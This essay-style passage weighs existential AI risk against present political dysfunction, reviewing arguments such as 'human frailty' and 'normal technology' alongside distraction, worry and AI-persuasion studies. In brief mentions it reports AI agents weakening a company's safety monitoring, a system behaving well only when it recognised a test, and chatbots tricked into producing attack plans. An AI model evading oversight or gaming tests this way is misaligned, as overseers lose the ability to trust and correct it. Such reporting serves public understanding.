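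However, a risk can be high even when estimates of it are unreliable. A government that ignores a danger because nobody can measure it is also guessing, since it acts as if the probability were close to zero. Governments prepare for nuclear war between major powers even though there are no past cases from which to calculate its probability.

We can also be certain about a harm without being certain about the remedy. If a clinic that supplies HIV drugs closes and nobody replaces it, people will die. It is much less clear that a year of anti-corruption work in Washington would reopen one, so a donor who pays for that work is speculating too. Feedback is a better argument for starting with present problems. People who reopen a clinic can count the patients and try something else if nobody comes, whereas people trying to prevent a takeover by an AI system that doesn't exist yet may never find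 out whether they helped. This is a good reason to choose the present problem when the two dangers look similar in size, but a weak one if AI might kill a thousand times as many people.

### Do people who are suffering now come first?

Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism as well as to the probabilities. They define longtermism as the idea that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. If humanity's survival would mean 10 trillion future people, then cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 100 billion lives in expectation. That is about twelve times the number of people alive today, and far more than any hospital could save.

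People who put political problems first reply that a benefit to other people, however many there are, can't cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. If a faulty algorithm has wrongly cut off a family's welfare payments, the government owes that family a remedy, and funding research on superintelligence doesn't provide one. Most of us share some of this intuition. We would spend a fortune to rescue trapped miners, even when spending the same money on safety equipment in other mines would save more lives.

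But the case for working on AI catastrophe doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, was talking about the end of this decade, so the victims would be people already alive, including those whose rights AlgorithmWatch defends.

Rights can also be a reason to worry more about AI. Bode mentions, with some scorn, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. If that is even roughly right, AI companies are imposing a deadly risk on eight billion people who never agreed to it. Someone who simply adds up expected benefits might accept that risk in return for new medicines, but it should be harder to accept for someone who believes that benefits to some people can't justify violating the rights of others. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously themselves, but they reject a method under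 which those risks always take priority.

People who are suffering now have the strongest prior claim on whoever caused the harm. A government that closed clinics has a particular duty to the patients, just as a driver who hits a cyclist has a special duty to stop. A foundation choosing its first project has no such duty, so the argument gives it less reason to put present suffering first.

### Is the danger people and not software?

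Bode thinks the real problem with AI is bad people and ordinary ignorance, and complains that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in coverage of Coxon's resignation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* also blames people, and asks why society gives ruthless private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Some critics go further and treat talk of extinction as a distraction that suits the industry, including Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* and Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. But warnings of extinction can be true even if they suit the industry.

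The most careful version of this position is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. They reconstructed it from comments that critics had made in the press. "Frailty" covers poor knowledge and reasoning, vices such as selfishness and recklessness, and the failings of whole organisations. It can affect how people design an AI system, how they use it or how they regulate it. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

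1. AI poses an existential risk only where some human frailty is involved.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing those frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as superintelligence or an AI takeover.

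The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios. Someone who puts politics first can replace "human frailty" with "political dysfunction" throughout the argument. Premise 4 is then easy to accept, since corruption would be worth fighting even if computers didn't exist, but the other premises are harder to defend.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt premise 1. They imagine researchers in different places who each do something sensible, but whose results are dangerous only when combined. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human frailty. That seems right, especially since Swoboda and colleagues include collective limitations in their definition of frailty, but it makes the premise trivial. If every lapse of foresight counts as frailty, then every technological disaster involves frailty, and the advice to reduce it means little more than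 advice to make fewer mistakes.

The political version of premise 1 isn't trivial, because corruption and regulatory capture are specific failings, but it is probably false. An honest, well-staffed regulator could approve a system that the country's best scientists wrongly believed to be safe. When two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, and replacing a corrupt official would not have produced one. So the argument has a problem under either definition of frailty. If frailty means misconduct, some AI risks can arise without it. All of them may depend on frailty in the broader sense of any human limitation, but cleaning up politics would remove only some of those limitations.

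Premise 2 has a different weakness, because a necessary condition for a disaster can be hopeless to try to change. Nobody would drown if people could breathe water, but we can't prevent drownings by giving people that ability. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that some of the relevant frailties may be just as hard to overcome. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about its danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt human foresight in general.

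People can usually make up for poor foresight by learning from accidents. For example, investigators study a plane crash, and engineers make the next plane safer. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly. The argument from human frailty treats AI as one more technology and omits this possibility.

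Their objection to premise 5 is that people can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and may need the scenarios to know which failings matter. For example, a company that wants to stop its staff from delegating too much to AI agents has to consider what the agents could do with the access they're given. I think this defeats the claim that takeover scenarios deserve almost nothing. But it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, and a legislature that will pass only one technology bill this year has to choose which problem to address.

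### Would better institutions deal with AI as well?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight Institute, 2025) makes the most developed case for handling AI through ordinary policy. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and shouldn't think of as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their preferred policy is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is resilient to a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system planned it.

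Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't by itself refute this view, which is mainly about how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory, where organisations take years to reorganise around a new tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted the view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood it. They have also argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. In August 2026 they reported early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

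Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute), responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far. He argues that the risks are different, because new models can acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, and that governments may need to restrict what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that don't require extraordinary powers. They write that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay, 2026), and they expect the effort to help with later technologies and with democracy in general.

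Repairing institutions first is attractive because the same money can protect against more than one threat. A well-run public health agency, for example, can respond both to a new strain of flu and to a pathogen that someone designed with AI. Conversely, Müller and Spielkamp argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, that an eroded democracy may fail to coordinate, and that a society that cannot coordinate may be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they accept that part of their case needs empirical research. David Sirota reasons similarly when he calls corruption the "real" existential risk.

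The obvious reply is that political reform takes too long. In the FirstEnergy case in Ohio, four years passed between the corrupt law and the conviction, and that was one scheme in a country with working courts. If AI systems that can escape human control are three years away, most general political reform will come too late. Reformers would have to choose the few reforms that matter most for AI safety, which would mean working on AI safety.

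If the United Nations panel is right that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, even a well-run regulator could not order companies to use one. It could still refuse permission to build the systems, which is a strong reason to have a regulator that works. But a refusal in one country does little if a company in another goes ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also fits badly with Bode's diagnosis. If American regulators no longer function, nobody can carry out a policy of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this difficulty in their update, which discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Grossman writes that society has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, but those methods only help if somebody uses them. The argument from better institutions therefore depends on political repair coming before dangerous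 AI, so it is much more convincing to people who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly.

### What would justify putting AI first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risks from AI first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. Political problems would then no longer matter, because nobody would be left to face them. It would be strange for someone who believes this to spend the next few years on campaign finance reform.

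The word "if" in their title matters, because a conditional claim doesn't say when to act. To get from there to "AI first", one needs several more premises:

- Unless people prevent it, somebody will build a superintelligence before political repair could make much difference.
- Training will give it goals that nobody chose, and it will pursue them in ways that leave no room for people.
- It will defeat every attempt to stop it, including the first.
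- People can still prevent anyone from building it.
- Working on this directly will achieve more than repairing politics in general.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the premise that superintelligence would defeat every attempt to stop it, since they expect people to have many chances to intervene while AI still depends on human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject it, because they think people can keep control of the technology. The argument also assumes that superintelligence can be prevented, which is easy to overlook. If nothing could stop it, the best use of the remaining time might be to look after people who are suffering now.

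The last premise is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they propose an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Governments would have to negotiate the agreement, legislatures would have to ratify it, and rival states would have to check each other's compliance. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Bode less than it seems. All three want governments to restrain AI companies, but Yudkowsky and Soares would concentrate on a single treaty, while Bode wants American regulators to function again.

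The answer also depends on how likely one thinks it is that superintelligence will make every other political question irrelevant. If that is nearly certain, no other problem can compete with AI for priority. If the probability is 10%, AI might still deserve to come first, but there is a 90% chance that people will still have courts, taxes and elections and care very much whether they work. Most researchers report far less certainty than would justify dismissing every other political question.

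### Do "near-term" and "speculative" still separate the two dangers?

Daron Acemoglu, who also studied democracy and growth, argued in a Washington Post article, *The AI we should fear is already here* (Acemoglu, 2021), that the danger was what AI was already doing. He worried about surveillance and the effect of algorithms on democracy, and above all about jobs. He wrote that AI was nowhere near true reasoning and that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

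The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu had given evidence of present danger but no argument against future danger. Climate change is already causing wildfires, but that is no reason to think it won't cause famines in 2100. Alexander also found little evidence that AI was already harming employment. Acemoglu's own research had found that workplaces adopting AI hired fewer people for other positions, but it had found no detectable effect on employment across whole occupations or industries.

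Alexander accepted that AI would help people do evil more efficiently, but he said the same of electricity, which powers the fences of prison camps. He thought superintelligence was a separate problem because it would be "an entirely new class of actor", with values that people could only partly control. This is also an answer to Bode. People have always misused technology, and centuries of law and policing address that danger, but people have no experience of technology that acts against everyone's intentions.

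Alexander's readers found weaknesses in his reply. One objected that wildfires and famines come from the same process, whereas the narrow AI of 2021 might never lead to superintelligence. Another argued that fixing today's problems would teach people how to fix later ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander largely agreed with the second reader but thought researchers should also study small, harmless versions of future problems before the dangerous ones arrived. He mentioned a laboratory system that had learned to recognise when it was being tested, and that behaved well during tests and misbehaved otherwise.

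Five years later, that example looks more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in a test, though nobody has shown that it behaved worse outside one. The process that the first reader doubted has also continued, as AI has moved from narrow tasks to mathematics, programming and parts of AI research. But mass unemployment is still mostly a forecast. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu says that there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service has hardly changed. So some of what he called imaginary in 2021 has appeared sooner than the harm he called present.

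Acemoglu has changed his mind about what AI can do. He now says anyone who thinks it only produces plausible noise has their "head in the sand", and he is very worried about where it is heading. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he wants governments to redirect AI towards tools that make workers more productive. He doubts liberal democracy could survive if most people lost their jobs and their dignity. He sees the angry debate about AI as part of a wider political failure to discuss trade-offs and find common ground.

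Some people close to the technology now think that AI catastrophe, like political problems, is a near-term risk. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned in November 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. She also describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, in which investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. The test shows that safeguards against misuse are failing now. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a takeover, and Christiano's warning is one person's judgement.

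The last step, from AI agents that sometimes disobey to a permanent loss of human control, is still speculative, since nobody has observed such a loss. But the worst political outcomes are speculative too. In August 2026, when Lichtenberg asked about American elections, Acemoglu expected the November vote to go ahead and both sides' votes to be counted, but said "I have no idea" about the election two years later.

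## Does concern about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present problems?

Karl Bode calls talk of extinction from AI a distraction from American regulators that no longer function. This implies that people would pay more attention to those regulators if they heard less about extinction. Heavier coverage of extinction than of the regulators wouldn't prove this, because readers might have ignored the regulators anyway.

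Concern about AI catastrophe could make the public worry less about other problems, make the press cover them less, or make legislators give them less time and money. Any of these can happen without the others. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, so one story or bill can displace another. Worry has no such obvious limit, and people who start to worry about AI may worry as much as before about other problems.

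Most of the research is on whether concern about AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and job losses. There is much less evidence on Bode's complaint, which is that it distracts them from political problems.

### Where the argument came from

The distraction argument spread in the summer of 2023, after leading researchers signed the May statement on extinction. That June, a Nature editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial complained that doomsday talk encourages nations to race, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also complained that a small group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. It concluded, in a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not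 constructive.

Richards and colleagues expected a campaign to prevent human extinction from AI to distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, as well as from AI's present harms. They reasoned that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, that funders have limited money, and that public debate tends to settle on a few subjects because people take cues from each other about what deserves attention.

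Attention is limited, but concern about AI catastrophe doesn't necessarily take it away from present problems. Someone may read an article about human extinction from AI instead of one about football, or may go on to read about biased algorithms as well.

### What did the headline experiments find?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

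One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, or how large its impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

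The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The last column gives the probability of measuring an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
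| Capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
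| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, and they did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harm. Six of the seven results for immediate harm are increases, but only one is clearly larger than chance would explain. Perhaps reading about one danger from AI makes its other dangers easier to believe.

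The distraction argument predicts a fall like May's 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The uncorrected June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

Participants rated existential harm and immediate harm as having about the same impact. This would be strange if they were picturing the end of humanity, but many of them probably weren't.

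In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. That is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor approximation of following the news for months. People using a rating scale can also give every danger an 8 out of 10, but legislators have to choose which bill to debate.

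The main problem for the comparison with politics is that all the headlines were about AI, so no group read about bribery or a captured court. The earlier experiments included a question about the importance of other societal issues, but the article gives no result for it.

### Have politicians been distracted?

Swoboda and colleagues examined what institutions did as well as what people thought. They reconstructed the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms through four effects. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on laws about future AI.

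For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that companies would gain by frightening people about future AI, because frightened voters tend to want regulation now.

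In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that politicians can deal with present harms while the debate about extinction continues. But the debate may still have drawn some attention away from those harms, because legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time.

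Other evidence from 2023 counts against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Google searches for algorithmic bias rose after the extinction warnings, and prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August the Ford Foundation gave one of these critics' organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million, more than double its previous grant. Environmental politics is a looser parallel, since few people complain that fear of future climate tipping points distracts from the decline of bird populations today. However, most people who worry about one of those also worry about the other, which is less true of the present harms and catastrophic risks of AI.

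There were exceptions. People tended to search less about AI and copyright when interest in existential risk was higher, after a simple statistical model accounted for general interest in AI. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others.

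Interest in AI was growing very quickly in 2023, which weakens all the 2023 evidence. Present harms could have received a smaller share of the attention and still have received more attention than before.

Arvind Narayanan used to argue that concern about existential risk distracts from the present harms of AI, but has since said he was wrong. He doesn't think it has done so either in individuals' opinions or in the work of the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners against existential risk and campaigners against present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, even though they generally won't work together. He remains sceptical of the case for existential risk, so he had no obvious reason to concede this.

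Others think the question about institutions is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the headline experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but says they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the urgency some people attach to superintelligence is reflected in how they allocate resources. But spending on AI catastrophe is a distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present problems.

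### Do warnings of extinction move the public at all?

If few people respond to warnings about AI catastrophe, those warnings are unlikely to draw much attention away from present problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

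Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only the relative appeal of messages, so one that comes last can still persuade some people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner might say. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, even if their main concern is catastrophe.

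AI as a whole was also a low priority for the public in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, mental health and climate change in importance. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People can tell a pollster they are worried about something they otherwise rarely think about.

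In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. That was before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the companies' disclosures about misbehaving agents that autumn, so AI may well rank higher as a political issue now.

Low public concern about AI catastrophe makes it harder to argue that fear of extinction has distracted voters from corruption. It is weaker evidence that legislatures haven't been distracted. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that insiders and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public doesn't care much about. If so, lobbyists and a few committed legislators could put AI catastrophe on the agenda, or keep it off, regardless of what most voters worry about.

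### Does one crisis push out another?

None of the AI studies reports whether fear of AI reduces concern about a problem unrelated to AI. The nearest test comes from research on concern about climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic. Psychologists had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat reduces concern about old ones. Some earlier studies had found that concern about climate change fell during the recession after 2008, a much smaller shock than the pandemic.

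People talked less about climate change during the Covid pandemic. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as Covid spread in spring 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also found that people discussed climate change less on Twitter when Covid cases were higher.

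Worry was much more stable. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for Covid. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half.

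The survey isn't conclusive, because a third of the people questioned in 2019 did not answer again, and large climate protests between the two rounds may have offset some of Covid's effect. But Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, while worry about climate change did not fall. They suggest that attention to threats may be finite even if worry isn't.

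Some findings suggest that worry is limited. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that people expressed less fear and anxiety in tweets about the climate during Covid surges, although the effect weakened in 2021 and 2022. People may also rank a problem lower without worrying about it less. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which merely mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. A fall in support for a policy may matter more to politicians than a constant level of worry.

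Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey, based on telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, found the opposite of crowding out. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected. Anxious people may report more worry about everything, and the war's damage to the environment may also have raised concern. Still, if people had only a fixed amount of worry, those most affected by the war should have been the least worried about extreme weather.

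Covid disrupted people's lives far more than the debate about AI extinction has. If it barely reduced Britons' concern about the climate, warnings about superintelligence probably haven't made many people less worried about corruption. Crowding out is more likely where space or time is limited, as on a front page or in a committee's calendar. But a technology committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence is more likely to postpone one on deepfakes than a bribery investigation, which is usually another body's responsibility. Political dysfunction can also draw attention away from AI, as it did during the 2025 shutdown, when Congress had less time for any AI issue.

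## How does AI already strain weak democratic politics?

Chatbots can argue about politics, campaigns can fake videos of their opponents, and police cameras can pick out faces in a crowd. Researchers can already study these uses without guessing about future systems. AI compounds political dysfunction only if it does more damage where courts, newspapers or government agencies were already weak. If fake videos reduced trust by the same amount in every country, they would harm politics everywhere without compounding existing dysfunction. Testing for this requires comparing AI's effects under stronger and weaker institutions, and few studies do.

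### How persuasive are chatbots?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 10-point effect therefore means that the average rating was 10 points higher than the control group's, not that one person in ten changed sides.

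When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Extra training mattered more. In one method, a second model chose the most promising of at least a dozen draft replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. That made it about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so a group that wants a persuasive chatbot doesn't need a leading company's help.

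A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. When researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that has to produce enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

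In a companion study in Nature, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. The 2,306 Americans who took part before the 2024 presidential election all knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). Science News gives different figures, with the pro-Trump chatbot more effective, but the shifts were about four points or less in both accounts and seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

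The effects were much larger, about 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. They estimate that political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

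These country differences are the closest thing to a test of whether weak politics makes persuasion easier. They suggest it makes persuasion harder, though three countries are far too few to settle the question. American voters are deeply polarised, yet they were persuaded least, probably because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump. Polarisation may protect people from persuasion while it damages politics in other ways.

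AI is also better at text-based persuasion than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. But when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its main advantage seems to be that it can write a 294-word reply almost instantly, while a debater takes a minute and a half to write 54 words.

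AI persuasion also affects what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 14,779 British adults, in which a chat with AI made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters even if it changes nobody's mind.

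Not every study finds that chatbots are unusually persuasive. In an experiment on 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that a chatbot persuaded people more than a 30-to-60-second campaign video.

### Do chatbots persuade people in everyday use?

All of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other familiar features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment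 to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them about ten times as far. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the quiet persuasion by about one, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

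The quiet version failed mainly because the subject rarely arose. Participants had at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of a basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of the group never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits into conversations about work and money, so an argument about abortion would probably have been even harder to introduce.

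This is good evidence that the earlier experiments overstate the danger from everyday chatbot use, but it is less reassuring about elections, when voters may raise the subject themselves. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.

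Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to change many minds would have to do it openly, which would be easier to regulate and would drive users away. Both constraints depend on institutions, and a government that controls the country's only popular chatbot faces no regulator and can't lose users to a competitor. Propaganda through such a chatbot might work much better than it did in California, but no experiment has tested this.

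### What happened in the 2024 and 2026 elections?

Before the 2024 elections, Kreps and Kriner warned in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) of immediate and severe consequences. They expected AI-generated messages to mislead officials about what the public wanted. They also thought voters who could no longer tell what was true might believe nothing or rely even more on party loyalty. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election".

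The most dramatic predictions did not come true. At the end of 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intention to deceive in half of them. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

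Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which a liberal candidate discussed rigging the vote. People who think AI has already decided an election often cite this case, but Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), who studied it, found no good evidence that the recording changed the outcome. David Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that it may have swayed a "razor-thin contest", but the candidate's party finished about five points behind the winner. De Nadal and Jančárik thought Slovaks were receptive to the recording because they had little trust in institutions and because some of their politicians spread disinformation themselves. It is plausible that these existing weaknesses made the fake more effective, but this is one case, and nobody knows how the same recording would have been received in a country with more trust in institutions, such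 as Denmark.

AI-generated political advertising was much more common before the 2026 US midterms than in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by October. Spending on the ads counted by September was just under $80 million, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October it was over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, Xinhua reported. All of these figures are probably underestimates, because many ads carry no label. The overall political advertising market was still much larger, with spending already near $2 billion in May, according to the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

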